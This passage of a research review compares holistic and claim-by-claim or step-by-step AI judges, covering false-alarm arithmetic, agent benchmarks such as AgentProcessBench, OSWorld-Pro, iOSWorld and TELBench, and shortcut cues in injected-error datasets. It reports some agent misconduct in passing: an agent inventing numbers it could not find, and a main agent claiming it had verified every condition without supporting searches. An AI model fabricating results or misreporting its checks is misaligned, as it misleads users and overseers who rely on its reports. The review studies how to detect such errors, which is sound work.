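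On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer into claims matched or beat the holistic verdict for every judge, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini and Sonnet. In one example, a candidate was asked which side of the road you have to drive on and answered that it is the right. The reference says that it depends on the country. Opus called the answer partially supported when judging holistically, but unsupported when it checked the claim against the reference.

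The labels come from a mechanical rule, under which an answer is incomplete if it leaves out anything in the reference, even something the user didn't ask for. Zhang also labelled 60 rows by hand and disagreed with the rule on nine, all from ASQA. In one, the question asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The candidate gives the correct date but leaves out when Congress passed the amendment, and Zhang accepted it. This reversed the order of the methods:

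| Correct out of 60 | Holistic | Split the answer | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, mechanical labels | 55 | 53 | 59 |
| Opus, Zhang's labels | 52 | 54 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, mechanical labels | 50 | 49 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, Zhang's labels | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Gemini, mechanical labels | 50 | 48 | 55 |
| Gemini, Zhang's labels | 53 | 55 | 52 |

The differences are small, and they rest on the opinion of one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. But splitting the reference clearly makes a judge stricter about completeness, which is useful only if the reference contains what a good answer needs. In another test, on 100 answers that models had written in full, judges that split the reference called only 16% to 38% complete. Some of those answers really were incomplete, so the test can't show how many objections were wrong.

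None of the three datasets contains long answers that are correct except for one false sentence, which is where claim-by-claim judging ought to help most. The incomplete ASQA answers contain no false statements, and the TruthfulQA answers are too short for one to go unnoticed.

### Naturally occurring errors in dialogue summaries

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) examines these more hidden errors. A Llama model summarised 192 conversations between people and AI assistants, and trained annotators marked which of the 835 summary sentences contained each type of error. About 70% of the summaries had at least one hallucination, and most error types typically affected a single sentence in a summary.

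Judges then examined each sentence for errors, and the researchers combined the results into a verdict on the summary. With a detailed list of error types in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 62.5% on sentences and 68.4% on whole summaries, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 reached 60.6% and 67.2%. With only a basic definition of hallucination, both scored about 58.5% on sentences. Breaking the text into sentences was not enough for these judges to find the errors reliably.

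The researchers also asked about one type of error at a time:

| Error | GPT-5, sentences | GPT-5, summaries | Claude, sentences | Claude, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the wrong order | 64.9 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 73.4 |
| Changed meaning | 58.7 | 55.0 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| A speaker's statement presented as fact | 86.7 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 56.8 |
| Part of the conversation left out | 81.9 | 82.9 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

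Both judges were close to chance at detecting changed meaning, such as a summary that replaces mushrooms with tofu. They were better at recognising that a summary had events in the wrong order than at identifying the sentences responsible. For omissions, the judges checked each turn of the conversation instead of each summary sentence, which resembles splitting the reference. GPT-5's best result on whole summaries was for omissions, but Claude did poorly on them.

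Ramnath and colleagues didn't test a holistic judge, so we can't tell from their results whether one would have done better. Their results do show that good verdicts on sentences can combine into a poor verdict on a summary. When checking for statements wrongly presented as fact, Claude scored 76.1% on sentences but only 56.8% on summaries. If one flagged sentence is enough to flag a summary, false alarms could cause this drop. For example, a judge that flags 15% of sound sentences would flag about half of sound four-sentence summaries.

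### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose an answer contains $n$ sound claims, the judge wrongly flags each with probability $q$, and one flag is enough to reject the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting a sound answer is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 20 claims and a 3% false-alarm rate, this is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%.

| Sound claims in the answer | Answers flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate | Answers flagged at a 3% false-alarm rate |
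|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% |

These lengths are realistic, since the biographies in FActScore averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model. The judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per claim to wrongly reject fewer than 5% of correct 20-claim answers.

The mistakes may not be independent. If a misleading source causes several false alarms in the same answer, the same number of false alarms affects fewer answers. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of sound claims, the share of sound 20-claim answers with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 3%, if every claim in the affected answers is flagged, to 60%, if no answer has more than one false alarm.

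Suppose 100 of 1,000 such answers contain one false claim, and the judge catches a false claim 80% of the time. Assuming independence again, it flags about 89 of the 100 faulty answers, some of them because of a false alarm on a different claim. It also flags about 410 of the 900 sound answers, so more than four in five flagged answers are sound. Requiring two flags would cut the share of sound answers flagged from 46% to 12%, but the judge would then flag only 37% of the faulty ones. The rule makes local errors harder to find because an answer with one false claim usually gets only one correct flag.

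*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) shows how easily small error rates can undermine claim-by-claim checking. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four search methods, then audited all 606 flags. In 284 cases (47%), the claim contradicted the guidelines. The checker was wrong in 235 cases, and in the other 87 the claim followed another source or another version of the guideline.

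The checker accepted about 14,300 claims, so its outright mistakes affected fewer than 2% of the sound ones. Those mistakes still made up 39% of the flags because sound claims far outnumbered false ones.

A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From this sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. That would mean the checker missed about 450 errors, more than the 284 it caught, although the 95% interval runs from 95 to 963. One error it missed was a heart-rate threshold given as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

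A single run of the check flagged 36% to 41% of the false claims that the audit had confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. But the combined flags also include every run's false alarms. The system then rewrote flagged claims, which fixed many errors and introduced others. Of the 49 real errors flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the rewriting.

Other checkers make the opposite mistake of being too lenient. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) had two people review 741 of a judge's verdicts on facts in meeting summaries. When both people disagreed with the judge, it had been too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases. Leniency can also depend on the kind of error. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test of legal claims, the model GLM-4.7 accepted 1.18% of claims that the court's decision contradicted, but 9.55% of claims that the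 decision didn't mention.

### What averaging does to a single false claim

FActScore averages the verdicts on individual claims, which prevents one false alarm from failing a whole answer but also makes a single real error hard to detect. In a biography with 40 claims, one false claim lowers the score by only 2.5 points. A checker that wrongly flags 3% of true claims lowers the score by about 3 points even when every claim is true.

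An average can also look accurate when many of the individual verdicts are wrong, as it did for the trivia judges that Thakur and colleagues tested. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts better than a method based on a small Llama model. But ChatGPT mostly erred by being too lenient, so it overestimated some scores. The Llama method erred in both directions and its mistakes largely cancelled out, so its average was often closer to the human one.

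A majority vote is riskier still, because it accepts an answer with two true claims and one false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes using this rule, yet reports that splitting improved accuracy on all five of its fact-checking datasets by 0.2 to 25.8 points, with the largest gain on dense scientific claims. This is some of the strongest evidence for splitting, but catching lone errors is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because a strict majority vote would hide them.

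Splitting a claim into parts often adds little when the model is strong and the evidence is already supplied. *MiniCheck* (2024) required every part of a claim to pass and found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared several ways of splitting short claims with checking each claim directly. Direct checking was slightly better with a large Qwen model (an F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 for the best splitting method) and clearly better with a smaller one (87.6 against 83.5). The main reason was the any-error rule, under which the judge rejected the whole claim if it rejected any part. Some of those rejections may have been right, since the researchers found that many apparent mistakes came from faulty or ambiguous labels.

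These tests used short claims, so they are weak evidence about long answers. They also supplied the evidence, so they did not measure whether splitting may help a judge search for it. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split news rumours into parts and had people select evidence for each part. Splitting significantly improved the verdicts when each part came with its own evidence, but it did not help, and often made them worse, when every part came with the same block of evidence. The improvement was a best case, because the model also received the correct verdict on each part.

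### Context and errors between sentences

Some claims become misleading when a judge separates them from their qualifications. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence putting France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding its overseas departments. If the judge checks only "France has a population of 64.5 million", it may compare the number with one that includes those departments and wrongly reject the claim. Their method keeps the date and the exclusion attached to the main claim. They still count each qualification separately in the score, because a judge that scored everything as one unit would give no credit for the population if only the year were wrong.

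In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measured how losing context affects accuracy by having small open models check claims under the headings who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a set of short claims based on Wikipedia, Gemma 2 9B was 88.7% accurate when it gave a direct verdict and 61.1% accurate when it used the headings. When it checked the evidence again against the full claim, its accuracy rose to 78.7%. Splitting can also make a judge too lenient. If one document confirms who was involved and another confirms the date, each part passes, even if the documents describe different events.

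A false impression can also arise from sentences that are all true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example in which Mike's violence leads to a breakup, and his former partner Amy then goes out with someone else. If a summary puts Amy's date first, the date seems to have provoked the violence. Every event happened, so a judge that checks the events separately finds nothing wrong.

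The researchers made 1,303 sets of such summaries from books and television scripts, then measured how often a judge scored an accurate summary above a reordered one. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, did so 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same model did so 64.2% of the time when it gave one holistic verdict. That is still poor, and GPT-4o mini is an old, small model. But a better model would not remove FActScore's limitation, because a judge has to compare events to notice that they are in the wrong order. When Zheng and colleagues added a check on the order of events, their method beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

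*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim into parts will preserve its truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead if readers infer more than the evidence supports.

### What the extra checking costs

When the judge does every step in one call, the number of extra tokens depends mainly on how much it has to list. GPT-4.1 used an average of 410 tokens per ASQA answer for a holistic verdict, 475 when it split the answer, 526 when it split the reference and 701 when it split both. On QAMPARI, which has long lists, the averages were 420, 676, 701 and 981, in the same order. Splitting the reference was therefore worthwhile on ASQA, where it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 21 points with 28% more tokens. On QAMPARI, it took 67% more tokens and didn't improve accuracy.

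Checking each claim in a separate call costs more because the judge has to read evidence every time. *MiniCheck* put the increase at two to four times for short claims and advised against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy. The cardiology system used about 33,000 input tokens per answer, including the rewriting, which cost less than two cents with a cheap checker.

At that price, having a person investigate false alarms may cost far more than the checking. A stronger model can help direct that person's time by reviewing the claims that the first checker accepted. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and the doctor found that three of the 11 were wrong. Among 89 claims that GPT-5.4 had also accepted, two were wrong.

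## How do whole-run and step-by-step judges compare on AI agents?

A judge can divide an agent run into steps much as it divides an answer into claims, but an agent's steps also affect one another and the world outside the text. A run may contain hundreds of actions, and the evidence about one may be in a screenshot or tool result from much earlier. Many mistakes do no lasting harm, as when a search finds nothing and the agent tries another. Other mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, can do permanent harm even if the agent finishes the task.

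### A passing run with a bad step in it

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the March invoice to Dana.

| Step | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "March invoice" and finds nothing | 0 |
| 2 | Opens the invoices folder and finds the file | +1 |
| 3 | Emails the file to Dan, a different contact | −1 |
| 4 | Notices the mistake and emails the file to Dana | +1 |
| 5 | Tells the user that Dana has the invoice | +1 |

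The labels follow the scheme in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of tool-using agents. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Step 4 gets +1 because correcting an earlier mistake counts as progress.

A program that checks Dana's inbox for the invoice passes this run, and by that test the verdict is correct. But the verdict doesn't show that Dan has the invoice too. Averaging the step labels could also hide this, just as averaging over the claims in a long biography hides a single false one.

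Successful runs often contain wrong steps. In AgentProcessBench's successful runs, people marked 3.8% to 14.0% of steps wrong, depending on the set of tasks. On the customer-service tasks, that is about one wrong step per successful run. A failing verdict is no better a guide to individual steps, since people marked 26% to 64% of the steps in failed runs correct.

### AgentProcessBench: step accuracy and final-verdict accuracy

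The benchmark contains 1,000 runs, in which five models each attempted 200 tasks. The tasks involve searching for answers, calling software tools or serving customers. Two experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps and agreed on 89.1% of them (kappa = 0.767).

The experts could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. To check this, Fan and colleagues had other annotators relabel 100 runs without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, so any influence was probably modest.

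The researchers then tested 20 models as judges, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-5.2. Models that labelled steps more accurately also tended to judge more accurately whether the whole run had succeeded, with a strong correlation of 0.81. However, a more capable model is likely to be better at both tasks, and the correlation doesn't show that a judge with the right final verdict on a particular run has also labelled its steps correctly. Some Llama and Qwen models had about the same final-verdict accuracy (57%) but very different step accuracy.

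A judge with high step accuracy can still miss errors. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but the first error it flagged matched the first one people flagged in only 65.8% of runs, counting runs where neither found an error as matches. On one set of tool-calling tasks, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning labelled 77.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right in only 40.8% of runs. Most steps in that set are good, so a judge that gave every step +1 would match the human labels on roughly three-quarters of all its steps.

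The judges the researchers examined most closely gave too many +1 labels. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often depends on what happens afterward. For example, a search may look useless until the agent uses one of its results ten steps later.

### Choosing the best of eight runs

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help a judge choose among eight attempts at a research task. One method took the first run the judge considered successful. Another took the run with the highest share of +1 steps. A two-stage method kept the runs the judge considered successful, then used the step labels to choose among them. The table shows how often each method chose a run that had succeeded.

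| Judge | Final verdict | Share of +1 steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

The two Qwen judges did better with their step labels than with their final verdicts, while the stronger judges did slightly better with final verdicts. All five did better with both signals than with the final verdict alone, though the weakest did best with step labels alone. A majority vote among the eight answers, with no judge, scored 49.1%, and only three of the five judges beat that using both signals. A perfect judge would have scored 77.4%.

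These differences come from a small number of tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests a test of 53 tasks, so the largest gain among the stronger judges (from 56.6% to 64.2%) is four tasks. The final-verdict method was also at a disadvantage because when the judge passed several runs, the method could not rank them and took the first. A judge that gave each run a graded score might have narrowed the gap without looking at steps.

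Counting correct steps also has a weakness. The smallest agent in the benchmark completed the fewest tasks, but a fairly high share of its steps were correct because it gave up early on hard tasks, before making more mistakes.

The labelling rule also affected the results. AgentProcessBench gives −1 to every step that depends on an earlier mistake, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. When the researchers told the judges to assess each step independently instead, DeepSeek with thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek without thinking rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Tracking how a mistake spreads seems to help strong judges, but weaker ones may do it unreliably.

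### OSWorld-Pro: the same judge at three levels

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges assess steps, subgoals and whole tasks in the same runs. The benchmark has 305 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck from the same figures. Tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order, and an average run takes 55 steps.

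For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Labelling one run took 5 to 20 hours. A reviewer independently labelled each run, so the judge's score can be compared with a human's. The best judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question | Judge | Second person |
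|---|---|---|
| Step: which subgoal? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Step: is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step: did it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step: did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Subgoal: did the agent ever complete it? | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Task: what share of subgoals did it complete? | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The step scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The subgoal score is accuracy. The task score is 100 minus the average error of the judge's estimate, in percentage points.

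The judge scores nearly as well as a person in the last two rows but is much worse at deciding whether a single step helped, so a developer who saw only those rows would overrate it. The subgoal score doesn't measure this weakness, because a subgoal counts as complete if the judge marks it complete at any step. A judge can get full credit even if it picks the wrong step or accepts many useless clicks along the way.

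A score of 61.9 is poor for judging whether a subgoal was possible. People marked about 15% of steps as working towards something impossible, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist, and a judge that always answered "possible" would score about 46. More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol answer "impossible" less often, from 9.7% of steps with reasoning switched off to 5.1% at the highest setting. The researchers suspect that these questions are more subjective than the others, and people agreed slightly less often on them. But people still scored above 90 against each other, so subjectivity can explain only part of the gap.

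Step labels also show wasted work in runs that complete the task. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Some irrelevant actions, such as clicking through menus, only waste the user's time and money, but others can change files or settings.

The judge read the whole run before labelling individual steps. The researchers had originally used a separate call for each pairing of a step with a subgoal, so a run with 55 steps and 9 subgoals needed 495 calls just to establish what the agent was working on. They next judged one step per call, telling the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. Finally, they put every screenshot and action into one call and asked for labels on all the steps. They don't report how accurate the earlier designs were, so the results don't show how much the full context helped.

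The single call can contain hundreds of screenshots, and among the models the team tried, only the GPT-5.6 family could process it. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 82 cents per run at its highest setting. Luna, the smallest model in the family, cost about 5 cents and judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly, but scored only 52.8 on step progress.

### iOSWorld: when judging one screenshot at a time did worse

*iOSWorld*, by Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), directly compares a judge given the whole run with one given a single screenshot at a time. The researchers built 26 iPhone apps containing data for a fictional user, Jordan Avery. They gave agents tasks such as finding Jordan's most common taxi route and booking a ride along it. Each task has a list of criteria that a successful run should meet, with 8.4 criteria on average.

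Four people graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 Mini then graded the same runs in two ways. As a whole-run judge, it received every screenshot and action together and gave a verdict on the run and on each criterion. As a screenshot judge, it saw one step at a time and listed the criteria that were now satisfied. A criterion passed if the screenshot judge listed it at any step.

| | Whole-run judge | Screenshot judge |
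|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on success | 89% | 80% |
| Kappa on success | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa on individual criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Unmet criteria wrongly passed | 79 | 188 |

People marked about a third of the 1,094 criteria unmet, or roughly 360. The whole-run judge therefore passed about 22% of the unmet criteria, and the screenshot judge about 52%. The screenshot judge was much more lenient, which made it miss more of the agent's failures but also wrongly reject fewer criteria. Its overall accuracy implies that it rejected only about 20 criteria that people considered met, compared with 69 for the whole-run judge.

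The maximum rule can produce this leniency from a very small error rate. These runs averaged about 34 steps. If the judge wrongly marks an unmet criterion satisfied on 2% of screenshots, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that the criterion passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{34} \approx 0.50$$

False alarms accumulate in the same way in claim-by-claim judging, but here the result is missed errors.

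The rule also can't reverse a verdict that a criterion is satisfied. Suppose the task is to set an alarm for 6:45. The time picker shows 6:45 as the agent scrolls past it, and the agent then saves the alarm at 7:00. A judge that sees only the first screenshot might reasonably mark the criterion satisfied, and the later screenshot can't change that. Using only the last screenshot wouldn't solve the problem, because evidence of an earlier success, such as a sent message, may no longer be on the screen.

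Missing context can make the screenshot judge's verdicts wrong even before they are combined. To decide whether an agent found Jordan's most common route, a judge has to compare several trips, which may not fit on one screen. The screenshot judge's prompt also included the agent's reasoning, while the whole-run prompt listed only actions, screenshots and the final answer. If the agent confidently named the wrong route, the screenshot judge's input included that claim and often little evidence against it. The experiment changed the context, the prompt and the combining rule together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference between the judges.

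The difference on whole runs is less certain than the difference on criteria. The two judges disagreed on about 29 of the 128 runs, and people sided with the whole-run judge on about 20 of those. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. When the full-sized GPT-5.4 judged whole runs, its kappa was 0.51, lower than the screenshot judge's 0.61, because it rejected 27 runs that people had passed.

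iOSWorld's result is good evidence against judging screenshots in isolation and keeping the most favourable verdict. It is not evidence against detailed verdicts as such, because the better judge also ruled on each criterion separately. Jang and colleagues suggest that a whole-run judge was sufficient because their tasks were short, with at most 50 steps. Much longer runs may overwhelm a judge that has to read everything at once.

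### How well judges locate the fault

Three other benchmarks test whether a judge can identify the *span* of a run that went wrong. A span can be one model call, one tool call or a longer stretch of work towards a single aim.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on TRAIL, a set of research and programming runs with human error labels. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced TELBench, which covers agents that answer difficult questions through long web searches. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) built *Counsel* by having people review the errors that judges flagged in customer-service and data-science runs.

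| Benchmark | Size | Highest score in the study |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 148 runs, 841 errors | 82% of flagged spans contain an error in research runs, 86% in programming runs |
| TELBench | 1,000 runs, about 12 spans each | F1 of 54.9 on faulty spans; finds the first error in 24.1% of runs |
| Counsel | 225 runs, 1,131 flags | 87% of flags are on a step with a real error |

The TELBench score is much lower partly because it is an F1 score, which counts missed errors, while the TRAIL and Counsel figures are forms of precision, which do not. A judge that flagged only one real error in each TRAIL run would score 100% while missing at least 693 of the 841 errors. None of the three studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better.

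### TRAIL: shorter inputs, with some context

On TRAIL, judging small parts of a run worked far better than judging the whole run at once. When GPT-5.4 read a whole run and listed its errors, 29% of the spans it flagged in research runs and 7% in programming runs contained a labelled error. The 82% and 86% in the table come from the same model inside a framework that evaluates spans separately. Some runs, including 22.6% of the programming runs, were too long for GPT-5.4 to read at once.

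The framework can show the judge neighbouring spans, and it adds separate checks on the whole run, such as whether the agent followed its plan or kept repeating a failed call. This result may therefore conflict less with the iOSWorld result than it seems to.

One example shows why both kinds of check are useful. An agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video, failed, and made them up. Both kinds of check caught the invented numbers. Only the checks on single spans caught a badly formed tool call, and only the whole-run checks caught that the agent had retrieved nothing relevant and kept repeating futile calls.

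Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, an AI evaluation company, and the framework is their own. Its advantage can't be attributed to shorter inputs alone, because it also uses many more calls and more specific questions than the single prompt. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that developers should divide up very long runs, provided the judge gets the context it needs for each part.

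### TELBench: right answers with unsupported steps

The deep-research study collected 2,790 runs and labelled the spans that introduced or relied on a harmful mistake. Failed searches and guesses that the agent later dropped didn't count. At least one harmful span appeared in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones.

In one successful run, the task was to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A helper agent reported a match for all seven talks, although the run contained no searches to support this. The main agent repeated the claim, said it had verified every condition, and gave the correct title. A judge that compares only the final answer with the reference would pass this run. Many of the judges that read the whole run also found no errors in it. The researchers suspect that the correct answer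 influenced these judges.

The DRIFT method checks claims while keeping track of the whole run. It first reads the whole run and lists the agent's important claims, noting where each one appears and which later spans rely on it. It then looks for evidence elsewhere in the run. Finally, it flags the spans where the agent committed to an unsupported claim or built on one. This distinguishes a harmless guess from one that the agent later treated as fact.

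With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, DRIFT raised F1 from 21.9 to 54.9, using about 60% more tokens than a single prompt. It also raised F1 by at least 17 points for each of the other three models. But even the best judge found the first error in only 24.1% of runs, and in 12.0% of the harder ones. Some of these misses may reflect uncertainty about which span to blame, a problem that audits of failure-attribution benchmarks have examined.

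Every run in TELBench contains at least one error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a judge flags an error in a run that has none. The labels may also over-represent errors that models can find, because two language models proposed the faulty spans before experts reviewed them. The experts could add others, but they would have been more likely to miss a subtle error that neither model had proposed.

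### Counsel: good flags, but an unknown number of misses

Counsel's judges examined each step separately, using only what had happened up to that point. Three experienced data scientists, who could see the whole run, then reviewed every flag. They decided whether the step contained an error and, if so, whether the judge had explained it correctly.

| Judge | Flags | Real error | Real error, correctly explained |
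|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

These percentages come from adding up the study's published counts. Its abstract gives slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for location and 65% for explanation. Either way, even the best judges often flagged the right step for the wrong reason. A developer who reads such an explanation could try to fix a problem the agent doesn't have.

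Some false alarms probably came from the judges' limited view. In one coding run, a judge flagged a sensible intermediate step too early. The judges also had instructions to flag anything inefficient, which probably led to more objections.

The reviewers saw only runs in which at least one judge had flagged an error, and they assessed only the flagged steps. Nobody looked for errors that all three judges had missed, so Counsel can't be used to calculate exact recall. But GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning correctly flagged 362 steps, so the runs contain at least that many faulty steps. Qwen3-235B correctly flagged 216, so its recall was at most 60%, even though its flags were the most reliable.

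## Can labels that locate errors mislead a judge too?

A step-level label marks which step of a run is faulty but doesn't show why. If the faulty steps in the training data also differ from sound ones in some irrelevant way, such as position or phrasing, a judge can learn to detect that difference instead of the error. It will then score well on similar runs without checking any step against the rest of the run.

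The risk is greatest when developers create the errors themselves. Human labels for agent runs are so expensive that Who&When, an early benchmark for locating agents' mistakes, has only 184 failed runs. It is cheaper to take a successful run, introduce an error at a chosen step and use that step as the label.

### Three benchmarks with injected errors

*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly, injecting an error, and letting the agent continue. Runs that still succeeded were left out, as *ReCast* (2026) explains.

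Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced the 9,533 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Aegis* by having a language model either tamper with an agent's prompt or replace its response with a faulty one. The labels name the faulty agents and their types of error, but not the steps where the errors occurred.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AFTraj, a dataset of about 2,300 runs that mixes injected errors with natural ones that agents made unprompted. For the natural errors, language models proposed the faulty step and other model calls voted on each proposal.

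Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined all three benchmarks for *cues*, meaning features that predict the label without any comparison between steps. They used four tests:

| Test | What the researcher does | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Input restriction | Gives a simple predictor only part of each run, such as one step's text | Whether a cue exists |
| Cue following | Moves or rewords the cue and leaves the error alone | Whether the judge uses the cue |
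| Residual accuracy | Scores the judge on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong | Whether the judge finds errors that the cue misses |
| Aggregation | Recomputes scores with another mix of errors or another metric | Whether the ranking of judges depends on those choices |

### ALFAgent: judges that learned where the text stopped

ALFAgent, one of the agents in Who&When Pro, plays a text game about finding and moving household objects. The benchmark includes 311 ALFAgent runs, each with 30 steps and one injected error. In one run, the agent notes at step 7 that a drawer is empty and the book isn't there. The error comes at step 8, when the agent decides that the book "has been accounted for" and goes to put it on the sofa. To detect this mistake properly, a judge has to compare the two steps.

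Xu and Gao trained a classifier that can't make such comparisons. It scores each step separately, based on the words in that step, and picks the one with the highest score. On tasks outside its training data, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. An even simpler rule, which picks the last step with any written reasoning, was right in 310 runs.

That rule works because of the injection method. The builders add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resume the run. In ALFAgent, the resumed steps contain actions and observations but no reasoning, so the reasoning stops at the error.

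The wording of the injected errors is a second cue. Of the 53 errors meant to show the agent stuck in a loop, 46 begin "Repetitive loop". The other seven, all at step 1, begin "No prior actions to repeat". Removing stock phrases like these barely hurt the classifier, which still found 98.4% of the errors. The same kind of classifier also found 95.2% of the errors made by smolagents, another system in the benchmark, whose reasoning nearly always continues to the end. Some injected steps may state their mistake so plainly that a careful reader needs nothing else to spot it, and the tests can't distinguish those cases from ones where the classifier relies on traces of the injection.

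Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on the step labels, twice each with different random seeds. To test whether these judges relied on where the reasoning stopped, they left the error unchanged and filled the empty reasoning fields after it, in one version with a repeated generic sentence and in the other with sensible task-related reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Judge | Original runs | Generic sentence added | Task reasoning added |
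|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100%, 99.7% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by about 41 points on the original runs, then lost between 31 and 99 points when task reasoning followed the error. The added text can't explain most of this drop, since the one-step classifier lost only 9 points from it. Position also matters, since adding the generic sentence before the error instead of after it did no harm in the second-seed models.

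The judges hadn't simply learned to pick the last step with reasoning. When the added text made step 30 the last such step, at most 8.4% of their answers at the old stopping point moved to step 30. Most of the answers that left the old stopping point went to other late steps. A researcher who checked only whether answers followed the cue would have missed the problem, which shows up as a drop in accuracy.

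The larger judge also learned something else, since even with the added reasoning it scored 17 to 22 points higher than the same model before fine-tuning. It may have become better at finding errors or learned the wording cue, which the added text left in place. Paraphrasing the faulty step didn't lower the second-seed judges' scores, but the wording cue remained, since the one-step classifier still found 273 of 285 errors.

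This experiment covers only one agent system and two small models, so it is too narrow to establish how often step labels cause the problem, but it shows that the problem can occur despite a nearly perfect score on new tasks.

### Always guessing the last step

A step's position can be a cue to the error in other runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always choosing the last step is right 88% of the time on one set of failed customer-service runs and 96% on another, though some of those runs have only one step.

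On 168 runs of a video-searching agent in Who&When Pro, the last-step guess was right 73.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 66.1%. GPT-4.1's residual accuracy looks respectable, because it found 27 of the 45 errors that the guess missed. But it also missed 39 errors that the guess got right. If $G$ is the share of runs that only the judge gets right and $L$ the share that only the simple predictor gets right, then

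$$\text{judge's accuracy} - \text{predictor's accuracy} = G - L$$

Here that is $(27-39)/168$, or −7.1 points. Residual accuracy covers only the gains, so researchers should report the losses next to it.

### AFTraj: a tie that depends on the mix of errors

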